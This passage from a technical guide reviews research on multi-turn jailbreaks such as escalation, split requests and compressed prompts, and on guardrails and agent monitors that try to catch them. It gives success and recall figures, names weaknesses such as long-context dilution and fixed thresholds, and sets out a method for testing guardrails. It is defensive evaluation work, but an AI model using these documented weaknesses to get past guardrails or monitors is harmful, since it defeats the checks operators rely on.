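MHJ is also limited because Li and colleagues released the system and user messages but removed all of the model's replies, along with many behaviours related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In an escalation attack, the violation appears in a reply, so testing an output rail on MHJ requires sending the messages to a model and collecting new replies. The new model may refuse at the second turn where the original complied, and the remaining messages would then respond to replies it never gave.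 If an output rail doesn't flag such a conversation, it hasn't necessarily missed a violation.

### Guard models on MHJ and similar conversations

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, ran Llama Guard 3 on the conversations in MHJ. To find out whether the conversations still worked as jailbreaks when compressed into one prompt, they tested each one in its original form and in three compressed forms. Each compressed form put all the user's messages into a single message with a fixed layout and left out the model's replies.

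| Input to Llama Guard 3 | Passed as safe | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original conversation | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Each compressed form | 56.6–58.5% | 41.5–43.4% |
| Best of the three compressed forms for the attacker | 71.0% | 29.0% |

The classifier missed about two thirds of the original conversations. Ha and colleagues give one figure for this condition and do not compare checking the last message with checking the whole conversation, so the misses cannot all be attributed to message-level inspection. Some may have happened because the classifier checked only one message, and others because it would not have recognised the harm however much of the conversation it saw.

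The compressed forms help separate these causes because they put every user message into the single message that the rail inspects. Recall rose by 8 to 10 points, but Llama Guard 3 still classified more than half of the conversations as safe, so access to all the requests was not enough for this classifier. The missing replies or the unusual layout may have lowered its recall, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

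Ha and colleagues say that compressed conversations get past guard models more often than the originals. Their table supports this only when an attack counts as successful if any of the three compressed forms passes. Guard models flagged each form alone more often than the original. The three forms also tended to pass or fail on the same conversations. At least one passed 71% of the time, compared with the roughly 93% expected if their results had been independent.

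The table has no false-positive rate, because every conversation in MHJ is an attack. *Defensive M2S* also uses a smaller test with 102 attacks related to MHJ and 93 harmless conversations. After training on compressed conversations, Llama Guard reached 98.0% recall on this test and flagged one or two of the harmless conversations, though this result comes from a single training run.

The same paper tested three guard models trained on full conversations, using 2,037 samples from SafeDialBench. Average recall over three training runs was 54.9% for Qwen3Guard, 75.1% for Llama Guard and 99.0% for a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Llama Guard's recall ranged from 65.8% to 91.5% across runs. All three models could read the complete conversation, so the amount of context available can't explain the differences between them. There is no false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, so a recall of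 99.0% could also come from a model that flags nearly everything.

None of these experiments compares two views of the same chat attacks using the same guard model and also counts false alarms. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did compare NeMo Guardrails with and without the conversation history. Pramod and colleagues' comparison of narrow and wide views, which limited false alarms, remains the more direct evidence, although it concerns agents.

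### Whether compression makes the turns unnecessary

Some evidence suggests that using multiple turns contributes less to these attacks' high success rates than it appears to. If a multi-turn jailbreak is only a single-turn jailbreak split across messages, or several attempts in a row, an operator might do better to improve a message-level rail than to build one that inspects whole conversations.

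Ha and colleagues base their argument on a comparison of attacks in original and compressed form. They sent both forms to four models and had another model score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.25 or above as a success, a threshold they had set by comparison with human judgements.

| Model | Original conversation | Range of the three compressed forms | Best of the three |
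|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The headline result, a gain of 17.5 points on GPT-4o, compares the best of three compressed forms with one original conversation. Individually, the compressed forms changed the success rate by between −7.8 and +14.3 points and beat the original in six of twelve comparisons. When only answers with the maximum score count as successes, they beat it in two of the twelve.

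Multi-turn jailbreaks often still work when the conversation is compressed into a single message, which counts against the idea that a slow build-up is essential. In many cases, the content of the user's messages was apparently enough, and the model didn't need to have agreed to anything earlier.

Having several turns may still help an attacker, for two reasons. First, the people who wrote the MHJ messages were reacting to one model's replies, but Ha and colleagues sent the same messages to different models. The attackers therefore couldn't adapt to the new models' replies, which is one of the main advantages of having several turns. Second, the compressed prompts were made from messages that someone had already found to work, usually over several turns. The experiment shows that an attacker can often deliver a working attack in one message, but it doesn't show that the attacker could have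 found that attack with only one message.

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied compression from the defender's side. They generated harmful and harmless conversations for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then searched the numbers each model uses to represent text for a direction that separates the two kinds. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

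The separation was best when the model received the full conversation with its turns intact. Removing the history or putting the whole conversation into one user message generally weakened it. The single message contained the same text, including the replies, and lacked only the boundaries between turns, which suggests that a detector may be able to use a conversation's structure as well as its words.

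Husieva and Alvarez also describe contrary evidence from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found in 2025 that compressed versions of Crescendo conversations produced internal representations similar to those of the originals. Bullwinkel and colleagues used five hand-made attacks on one model and examined the model's response, whereas Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, so both results may be right. Neither study tested a working guardrail, so an operator can't infer from a difference in AUROC inside the target model how much recall an external rail would gain.

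*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) uses another control, leaving the attacker's later messages unchanged and measuring how much of the earlier history can be removed. This is closer to an operator's problem than rewriting the conversation as one prompt. If the last messages still work after most of the history is gone, a rail with a short window may cover the part of the conversation that matters. Otherwise, the attack depended on early turns outside that window.

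### Whether several turns are just several attempts

A five-turn conversation gives an attacker up to five chances to obtain a harmful answer. If a study compares it with one single-turn prompt, a higher success rate might therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from the conversational format.

*AutoAdv* (2025) shows how much difference this could make. Its attacks succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time in a single turn, and the paper attributes the improvement to gradual steering and feedback from the model's replies. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once with a probability of

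$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88.$$

So repetition alone could produce a gap of about the same size. It would probably achieve less than 88%, because some goals are harder than others, which means real attempts at the same goal aren't independent. The steering may still have helped, but comparing five turns with one can't separate its effect from that of persistence.

The Crescendo results show a similar effect. The paper also tests many-shot jailbreaking, a single-prompt method that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On GPT-4, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 37.0% of runs and Crescendo in 56.2%. When one success in ten runs was enough, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 86% of tasks and Crescendo on 98%, so the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 12. On Gemini Pro it shrank from 47 points to 12. For both models, ten attempts with many-shot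 jailbreaking also succeeded on more tasks than a single run of Crescendo did on average.

Counting runs doesn't make the comparison fair either, since one run of Crescendo could include ten rounds and ten withdrawn questions. But not every success needed that many. Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns the automated attack took on each of 15 tasks against five models. It succeeded at least once in 72 of the 75 combinations, and in 13 of those the shortest success took a single turn. Those 13 mostly involved political or medical misinformation.

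*MultiBreak* (2026) addresses the argument from repetition by comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful intents and counting only the first attempt at each. The multi-turn conversations, which have two to six turns, still exposed more failures, and some of their prompts worked as attacks only in the context of the conversation. This is better evidence for an effect of conversation than a comparison that ignores the number of attempts. However, the single-turn prompts came from one attack generator, and a stronger single-turn method might narrow the gap.

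For an operator, the important difference between the kinds of conversation is what a rail can detect in each. If a message-level rail flags 30% of openly harmful messages, independently each time, and an attacker words an openly harmful request five different ways, the rail flags at least one of them about 83% of the time. Persistence then works against the attacker, provided that the operator acts on the first flag. False positives accumulate in the same way, so longer harmless conversations are also more likely to be flagged.

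When an attacker splits a harmful request well across messages, the rail gets no such repeated chances to catch it, and when the conversation escalates, those chances may come only in the model's replies. A high multi-turn success rate could come from any of these patterns, so an operator who knows only the rate can't tell whether to change the rail's classifier, add a rail on the output or have the rail check more of the conversation at once.

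### Results from 2026

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much published success rates depend on test conditions. They first reran five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, using each attack's original settings and its own judge of success. They then limited each attack to ten interactions with the model, three retries per turn and no restarts, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

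| Attack | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, common conditions | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, common conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo against GPT-5 under the original conditions, but Crescendo is ahead under common conditions. Both the number of interactions and the choice of judge contributed to the reversal. The smaller interaction budget alone cut Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 81.1% to 45.9%. Requiring three judges to agree, while keeping the larger budget, cut it to 20.8%. For Foot-in-the-Door, nearly all of the fall came from the stricter judging.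 Its success rate on GPT-5 was 65.4% with the smaller budget and 12.0% with the stricter judging.

The stricter figures may understate how often attacks succeed. Three judges that must all agree will reject some answers that would have helped an attacker, and a serious attacker may not stop after ten interactions. The common conditions are useful for comparing attacks, but the original ones are closer to what a persistent attacker could try, even if the judges' mistakes can distort the results.

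Zhang and colleagues found more evidence that repetition matters. They ran Crescendo's message-writing method many times, with one fixed strategy and some randomness, and compared it with X-Teaming's method, which plans a different strategy for each run. The two eventually reached similar success rates. Both methods are multi-turn, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single-turn method would have done as well with the same number of attempts.

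A combination of the strongest parts of the two attacks had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models when the number of interactions was controlled and a single judge decided the results. These included models newer than GPT-5, such as Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Multi-turn attacks therefore still worked on models released well after the first Crescendo experiments, though under the same conditions the best of the five original attacks succeeded only 25.2% of the time on GPT-5, compared with 67.3% on GPT-4o.

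Some of that improvement may come from the provider's own safeguards rather than a better-trained model. Zhang and colleagues note that their results for commercial models may include the effects of such safeguards, and they mention safety classifiers and monitoring for GPT-5 and prompt filtering for Gemini 3 Pro. They could not switch these off or see what text the safeguards checked. An operator who runs an open model behind a message-level rail can't assume the same resistance as GPT-5, because some of it may depend on checks the operator's system lacks.

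## Test a system with whole conversations

Attack studies test other people's systems, so an operator who wants to know what a particular guardrail catches has to run it on conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. The test needs harmful conversations, harmless ones that resemble them, and ones in which the assistant refuses. The operator needs to set the policy and threshold before seeing the results, because choosing them afterward tends to make the guardrail look better than it is.

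### Write the policy, then collect harmful conversations

The policy defines which conversations count as harmful. For the shop assistant, a rule that no reply may grant more than 10% off might be enough. The front desk also needs a rule about what a visitor may obtain over the whole conversation.

The policy should also say where harm begins. Pramod and colleagues gave the language model that labelled their data a workable rule: an action counts as harmful if carrying it out has itself caused damage, unauthorised access or an irreversible bad outcome. Reading public sources doesn't count, nor does writing a draft that nobody sends. If the guardrail accepts a custom policy, it should use the same one. When the researchers replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in categories with their own list, its recall on split tasks rose from 0.834 to 0.895, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

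Released research sets are the easiest source of harmful conversations. SafeDialBench has dialogues in English and Chinese. To build it, Cao and colleagues had people play the user and write each message in response to the last reply from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, and experts then reviewed every dialogue twice. Some dialogues ended because the model had firmly refused, so the operator still has to label every dialogue under the new policy. The operator can also use MHJ after generating the missing replies and checking which attacks still work. DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Chen and colleagues, covers splitting, but it contains only user messages, so it also needs replies.

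The operator should report results for escalation and splitting attacks separately, because an average would not show that a guardrail catches one and misses the other. None of the released sets covers the shop's discounts or the building's door code, so the operator also has to write some conversations that test the system's own rules.

### Add harmless partners and refusals

Each harmful conversation needs a harmless partner on the same subject and of the same length. If the harmful conversations are about chemistry and the harmless ones about holidays, a guardrail that flags all chemistry will look excellent. In a partner for the door-code conversation, a visitor might ask six questions about the building and get six short numbers in reply, such as a floor, a closing time and a bus route.

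Conversation length matters because each turn is another chance for a false flag. In Pramod and colleagues' main set of split tasks, harmful conversations averaged 30.4 messages and harmless ones 27.6. They also made a harder set by inserting harmless requests between the harmful ones, which raised the harmful average to 42.1 messages, but they kept the same harmless conversations for comparison. The false-positive rate for the harder set therefore comes from conversations about a third shorter than the attacks.

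The operator should then copy each harmful conversation up to the first harmful reply and replace that reply with a refusal. A guardrail that flags this version is reacting to what the user wanted or to earlier steps, because the assistant has done nothing wrong. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on its purpose. It may be a success if the operator wants to find users who attempt misuse, but a flag that ends the conversation or sends it to a human reviewer interrupts the user or takes up the reviewer's time without preventing anything. The results should therefore list these refusals separately.

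### Run the guardrail turn by turn

At each turn, the guardrail should receive only what it would have received in live use. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests whether language models can protect renters from scams, using a live version and a static version. In the live version, the model sees the conversation so far at up to five checkpoints, together with its own earlier responses, which tests whether it can intervene as the evidence arrives. In the static version, it gets the finished transcript in one prompt, which tests whether it can diagnose a scam from complete evidence.

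In a split attack, a guardrail that reads the finished door-code conversation has all six digits and the visitor's reaction to them, but after the third reply it would have had only three digits. A guardrail can therefore have high recall in a test on finished transcripts even if it would always have acted too late.

Blocking should be off during the test, and the operator should store the score for every message, as Pramod and colleagues did. The operator can then try any threshold later without rerunning the guardrail. The stored scores can also expose a broken test. When the researchers left a reasoning mode on in one model, the model used up its output allowance before giving a score, and the software recorded the lowest score instead. AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, which is no better than chance. The number of distinct scores also fell from 303 to 10, which an operator can check without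 labels.

### Fix the threshold on separate harmless conversations

The operator should set aside some harmless conversations to choose the threshold and use the rest to measure the false-positive rate. Under the any-turn rule, one high score is enough to flag a conversation, so only its highest score matters. With 100 conversations set aside and a false-positive budget of 5%, the threshold is the lowest value that no more than five of those highest scores reach. It then stays fixed for the rest of the test.

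A threshold set on one group of harmless conversations can still miss the target false-positive rate on the rest. Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on 58 harmless conversations, aiming for a 10% false-positive rate, and checked them on another 525. One monitor flagged 13.0% of those. Another flagged 1.3%, and its recall was 0.542, compared with 0.859 when the researchers chose the threshold on the evaluation data. Small samples and tied scores both contribute to this error. When many conversations share a score, moving the threshold past it changes all their verdicts at once.

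Some guardrails can't meet a strict budget for false flags. If a guardrail gives its maximum score to 15% of harmless conversations, every threshold flags either at least 15% of them or nothing. Four of the prompted monitors in the benchmark had this problem on split tasks at a budget of 10%. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma 4, the model that the researchers used most. Even 10% is a generous budget, since it allows 1,000 false flags a day on a service with 10,000 harmless daily conversations.

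### Report recall and the false-positive rate together

The result should be a pair of numbers, such as "80% recall with 5% of harmless conversations flagged". F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful conversations that the guardrail flags, $FN$ the number that it misses, and $FP$ the number of harmless conversations that it flags. Take the guardrail from the earlier worked example, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate per conversation, and keep the number of harmful conversations at 100:

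| Harmless conversations in the test | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 62% | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.6% | 0.03 |

The guardrail is the same in every row. Its F1 changes only because the share of attacks changes, and the researcher who builds a test set chooses that share. An F1 from a set that is half attacks is a poor guide to performance on live traffic, and F1 scores from sets with different shares of attacks aren't comparable.

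### How little 20 conversations prove

Suppose that the guardrail flags 18 of 20 harmful conversations. The measured recall is 90%, but another 20 conversations might give a different figure. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the limits

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ the number of conversations, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, this gives $0.836 \pm 0.137$, or about 70% to 97%. At one end the guardrail misses three harmful conversations in ten, and at the other it misses three in a hundred. The exact method that Li and colleagues used for their attack success rates gives a slightly wider interval, 68% to 99%.

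With 180 of 200, the Wilson interval narrows to 85–93%. The test also needs many harmless conversations, because a guardrail that flags none of 20 could still have a false-positive rate of 16%. Small samples make published results uncertain too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives an interval of 36–80% for an attack that succeeded in 9 of 15 trials.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Twenty rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent conversation than to twenty, so the real uncertainty would be larger than the interval suggests. The interval also applies only to conversations like those in the test, and a new kind of attack could have a success rate far outside it.

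### The Oxford benchmark

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published a test that follows most of these steps on a much larger scale. It contains about 6,200 synthetic traces, which are records of a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools:

- 1,165 traces of multi-step tasks, of which 582 are harmful tasks split into smaller requests and 583 are harmless;
- 582 more harmful traces with harmless requests inserted;
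- 1,644 refusals, made from 548 of the harmful traces by refusing at three different points;
- 2,828 prompt injections, in which a tool result contains a malicious instruction. The agent obeys it in 1,881 of them and ignores it in the other 947.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen used general language models with different prompts, and three used guard models: Llama Guard 4 with two sets of categories, and Qwen3Guard. They measured whether and when each monitor first raised a flag.

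To classify flags as early or late, they defined a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to a concretely harmful action until the tool call that completes the harmful goal. In one trace, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late. The median window was 10 messages long for split tasks and 2 for injections.

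The table gives results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4, with at most 10% of harmless traces flagged. "In window" is the share of harmful traces whose first flag fell inside the window. The researchers chose the best threshold for each measure separately.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall, split tasks | In window, split tasks | Recall, injections | In window, injections |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
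| Current assistant message | The assistant's action | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.815 | 0.624 |
| Full prefix | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.956 | 0.166 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Full prefix | The assistant's current action | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.997 | 0.949 |
| Quotes that another model call picks from the prefix | How suspicious the agent looks | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0.900 |

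The monitor that judges overall intent had the highest recall on split tasks, but it placed only half as many first flags inside the window as the monitor that reads the current message. Seeing more of the conversation does not explain this by itself, because the monitor that judges the current action from the prefix did better than the current-message monitor on both measures. The intent monitor also has a different classification task and runs on user and tool messages.

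Recall also improved for other models. Nine models ran both monitors that judge the assistant's action on the main set of split tasks, and all nine had higher recall with the prefix. The guard models also received the conversation so far. On the same set, Llama Guard 4 with the researchers' categories reached a recall of 0.895 and Qwen3Guard reached 0.693, compared with 0.953 for Gemma 4 judging the current action.

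What a monitor is asked matters for injections because every injection trace contains the malicious instruction, including those in which the agent ignores it. The content of the conversation is therefore much the same in both cases, but a monitor that judges the agent's action can tell them apart. Asking a better question helped more than longer reasoning did. On Qwen3.6, another model in the test, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered AUROC for all four prompts the researchers tried.

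### Early flags are not always mistakes

Nearly all the badly timed flags in the benchmark were early. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request just before the assistant's first harmful message, and got no credit because the window starts with the assistant's message. When Pramod and colleagues ignored scores on messages from users and tools, the monitor's share of first flags inside the window rose from 0.166 to 0.410. A flag one message before a harmful reply has about the best possible timing for an operator who wants to block that reply.

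The researchers also examined 21 flags that came more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message, which the researchers had deliberately labeled as coming before the harm. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one was unrelated to harm. The in-window figures are therefore low partly because of where the researchers decided harm begins.

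That decision is hard when an attack is split well across messages. If the front desk's policy forbids giving out any digit of the code, the window opens with the first digit. If it forbids only the complete code, the window may contain just the sixth reply, and a flag after the fourth digit would count as early even though it would have protected the building. An operator should therefore report early, in-window, late and missing flags separately, and read some of the early ones.

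Timing results also depend heavily on the threshold. The in-window figures in the table use thresholds that the researchers picked afterwards to get the best result. When they fixed thresholds in advance on the 58 harmless traces, the share for the monitor that judged the current action from the prefix fell from 0.433 to 0.214, below the monitor that read only the current message, which stayed at 0.334. On Qwen3.6, the monitor that read the prefix kept a small lead, 0.395 to 0.364. Recall hardly changed on average when the researchers repeated this with 500 different divisions of the harmless traces. This benchmark therefore provides good evidence that reading the prefix finds more split attacks, but not that it finds them at a better moment.

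Another timing measure treats every early flag as good. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, tested language models that could reject, question or comply with a possible fraudster in each round. Their score is the average, over $T$ rounds, of the share of fraud cases that the model has rejected by round $k$:

$$\text{AUSR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} P(\text{rejected by round } k).$$

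In a four-round conversation, rejection in the first round scores 1, rejection in the second scores 0.75, and no rejection scores 0. A model that rejected everyone immediately would get a perfect score, so this measure needs a false-positive rate beside it. Giving one model extra information about the accounts and contacts raised its score from 0.847 to as much as 0.978, but the share of harmless conversations it rejected rose from 36% to between 84% and 89%.

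### What the refusals revealed

Pramod and colleagues built each refusal trace by copying a harmful trace up to a chosen point and having the agent refuse there. They kept the thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of these traces on most models.

These monitors flagged the earlier preparation that the harmful trace and its refused copy share, but almost never the refusal itself. The monitor that judged overall intent, however, flagged 82–99% of the refused traces on nine models, and on most of those models it gave the refusal message an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because the tasks look like fraud, its explanation is further evidence that the user intended fraud. A high score is therefore a reasonable answer to the question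 in the monitor's prompt, but it isn't useful for deciding whether to stop the agent.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the researchers made the refusals using an earlier set of labels. When they relabelled the traces, the first harmful step moved in 294 of the 548 and disappeared in another 42, so many of the refusals no longer come exactly where harm begins.

### Limits of the benchmark

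One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's messages and invented the tool results for the split tasks. It knew the harmful goal while writing, which might have left clues for a monitor. Pramod and colleagues checked this by regenerating 50 harmful traces without showing the model the goal. The monitor that judged intent flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the new versions, so such clues probably don't explain that monitor's results, though the check didn't cover any others.

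The labels for where harm begins also come from a language model. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the traces, it chose the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces with split tasks, the labelling model found no concretely harmful action, and the researchers left those traces out of the recall and timing figures.

All the traces involve agents with tools, whose harmful actions often appear as explicit tool calls. Harm from a chat assistant may be spread over ordinary sentences and could be harder to locate. The benchmark also has nothing like an escalation attack that wears down a model's refusals, and the researchers list jailbreaks as future work. Its recall figures are therefore a poor guide to a chat guardrail's recall, but its comparisons between views and questions are still useful.

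### Let people attack the whole system

Replaying recorded conversations takes little effort and is repeatable, so it is a good way to compare two versions of a guardrail. But it understates what a person can do, because a recorded user cannot try another approach when the guardrail blocks a message.

Jain and colleagues tested whether recorded attacks work on other models. They had language models attack AI agents in simulated tasks, with up to 15 attempts each, and saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks. They then replayed each one three times against each of three models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they came from, but in only 12% on the other two. A tester who replayed these attacks against a new model would usually see them fail, and might wrongly conclude that the model was secure.

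The researchers also tested whether attackers benefit from seeing their failures. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the agent's responses succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers without that history succeeded in none of 36. Each attempt began a fresh session, and the experiment covered only three tasks, so it doesn't show how much adaptation helps within one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a test closer to that case. An attacker that chose each piece of a split task after seeing the previous answer solved 64% of the tasks, compared with 28% for one that followed a fixed plan.

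Pramod and colleagues had a model reword their recorded traces to make them harder to catch. At most 5 of 40 escaped the monitor and kept their harmful content. However, the model could change only the wording around actions the agent had already taken. The researchers contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where the agent is the adversary and chooses its own actions. There, 20 of 40 attacks escaped a monitor in all ten trials, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They say their benchmark cannot show where a live attacker would fall between these results.

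An operator should therefore follow the replay by having people attack the running system. The assistant needs the same memory as in live use, because memory can change the result. When Jain and colleagues let their agents remember earlier attempts, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 trials instead of 31. Testers don't need dangerous material. They can try to obtain an invented door code and compare the digits they get with the correct ones.

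The report on this round should state how many people took part, how long they had, how many times they could start again and whether they could see the guardrail's verdicts. It should give the round's success rate alongside the replay results, without averaging the two. The operator can add conversations that got past the guardrail to the replay set, each paired with a harmless one. If the operator also uses these conversations to improve the guardrail, the next test needs conversations that nobody has used for that.

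## Detectors that reread the conversation

At each turn, a detector that rereads the conversation receives all of the conversation so far, or the most recent part of it, and keeps no score from the previous turn. The detector can be a language model with a policy in its prompt, a smaller network trained on labelled conversations, or a measurement of the main model's internal activity. When an attack is split across messages, the detector can use any part that fits in its input, but some of these detectors catch fewer attacks when they receive more text.

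### A language model as judge

The simplest design needs no training. At each turn, the operator's code sends a language-model judge the policy, the conversation with every speaker labelled, and a question. The prompt that *TRACE* uses to adapt Llama Guard 3 includes a rule that a message which looks harmless alone is unsafe if the conversation is steering toward harmful content. The judge runs after each reply, and the system replaces a flagged reply with a refusal.

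Without that rule, a judge could read all six digits of the door code and still pass the last reply. But the phrase "steering toward harmful content" leaves the judge to guess where a conversation is going. An operator who knows what needs protecting can write a more exact policy that forbids any reply that completes the code when combined with earlier replies. The operator should also ask the judge about the assistant's current action, because asking about the user's overall intent led to many refusals being flagged in the Oxford benchmark.

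A judge can return a word, a number or an action. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", which gives the operator no threshold to adjust. If the operator runs the judge, however, the scores behind that word are available. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, use the difference

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe}),$$

where $\ell$ is the score that the model gives each possible answer before it picks one. A positive margin normally means "unsafe", and an operator can move the cutoff up or down. With a hosted model that hides these scores, the prompt can ask for a number instead.

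*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that monitors a conversation and either lets a turn pass or intervenes. The researchers gave the guardrails they compared with TrajSafe the same full history at every turn, so differences in results can't come from how much of the conversation each system saw.

### Why more text can weaken a judge

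Chen and colleagues tested how well guardrails find a harmful passage in a long text. They placed short labelled passages among harmless Wikipedia text, made versions from 256 to 32,768 words long, and ran 15 guardrail configurations on them. From the shortest to the longest version, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of harmless texts that the guardrails passed fell by about one point.

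| Recall | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |

Few chats reach 32,768 words, but a few long replies can add up to 1,024, and at that length Llama Guard 3 had already lost over two fifths of its recall. Results on short texts also don't reliably predict results on long ones. WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but detected almost nothing at 32,768, where about 40% of its answers were not in the required format.

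Guardrails could miss a harmful passage in a longer text because of the length itself or because the passage makes up a smaller share of the text. To separate the two effects, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Average recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% when the passage was surrounded by Wikipedia text, so the shrinking share caused most of the drop. In six guardrails examined internally, the weight given to the harmful passage in the verdict fell by a factor of three to five. Hiding everything except that passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%.

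The surrounding text in this experiment is irrelevant to the violation, unlike the earlier messages in a split attack, which contain the evidence. The results therefore apply best to conversations with one violating message or reply among many harmless ones. Checking the text in chunks improved the six guardrails' average result by 22%, but it would separate the pieces of a split attack. Keeping a message-level rail beside the full-prefix judge avoids that problem, since the rail can catch a violation that the judge misses in a long conversation.

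### A detector with two levels

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, try to keep a single harmful message visible while still comparing it with the rest. The researchers work at Zscaler, a security company. Their detector reads each message separately and then relates the messages to each other. (The paper calls each message a turn, so its limit of 24 turns is about 12 turns as defined here.)

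1. The detector cuts each message to 256 tokens, marks who wrote it and runs it through an encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers called vectors. The encoder has 278 million parameters. It produces one vector of 768 numbers that summarises the message and a separate vector for every token.

2. The detector adds information about position and speaker to each summary. It also adds one extra vector, which will come to represent the whole conversation.

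3. A small second network compares the summaries by self-attention. This updates each summary with a weighted mixture of all the others, so the representation of a late request can reflect an earlier refusal of the same request.

4. The second network then returns to the detail by cross-attention, in which the summaries draw on the token vectors of any message. A few telling words can thus affect the result even if the message's summary lost them. The network repeats steps 3 and 4 in four layers.

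5. The detector combines the results, giving some messages more weight than others, and outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. In the main test it flags a conversation at 0.5.

Encoding messages separately saves computation. Joining 24 messages of 256 tokens gives 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million token pairs to compare in each layer. Encoding them separately gives about 1.6 million pairs, and the second level adds far fewer.

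The savings come with limits on what the detector reads. It keeps only the newest 24 messages, so it can miss the first pieces of a split attack. It also truncates long replies to 256 tokens and leaves out the assistant's final reply. It therefore works as an input rail that also reads earlier messages. It can stop the assistant from answering but can't check the answer until the next turn.

### Results and ablation

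Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on another 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They compared it with general language models acting as judges. False-positive rates here are per conversation.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 as published |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.9394 |
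| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.8691 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.7682 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, flag if any of three checks is positive | 47.1% | 5.8% | 0.6072 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, flag if two of three are positive | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.5226 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.5136 |

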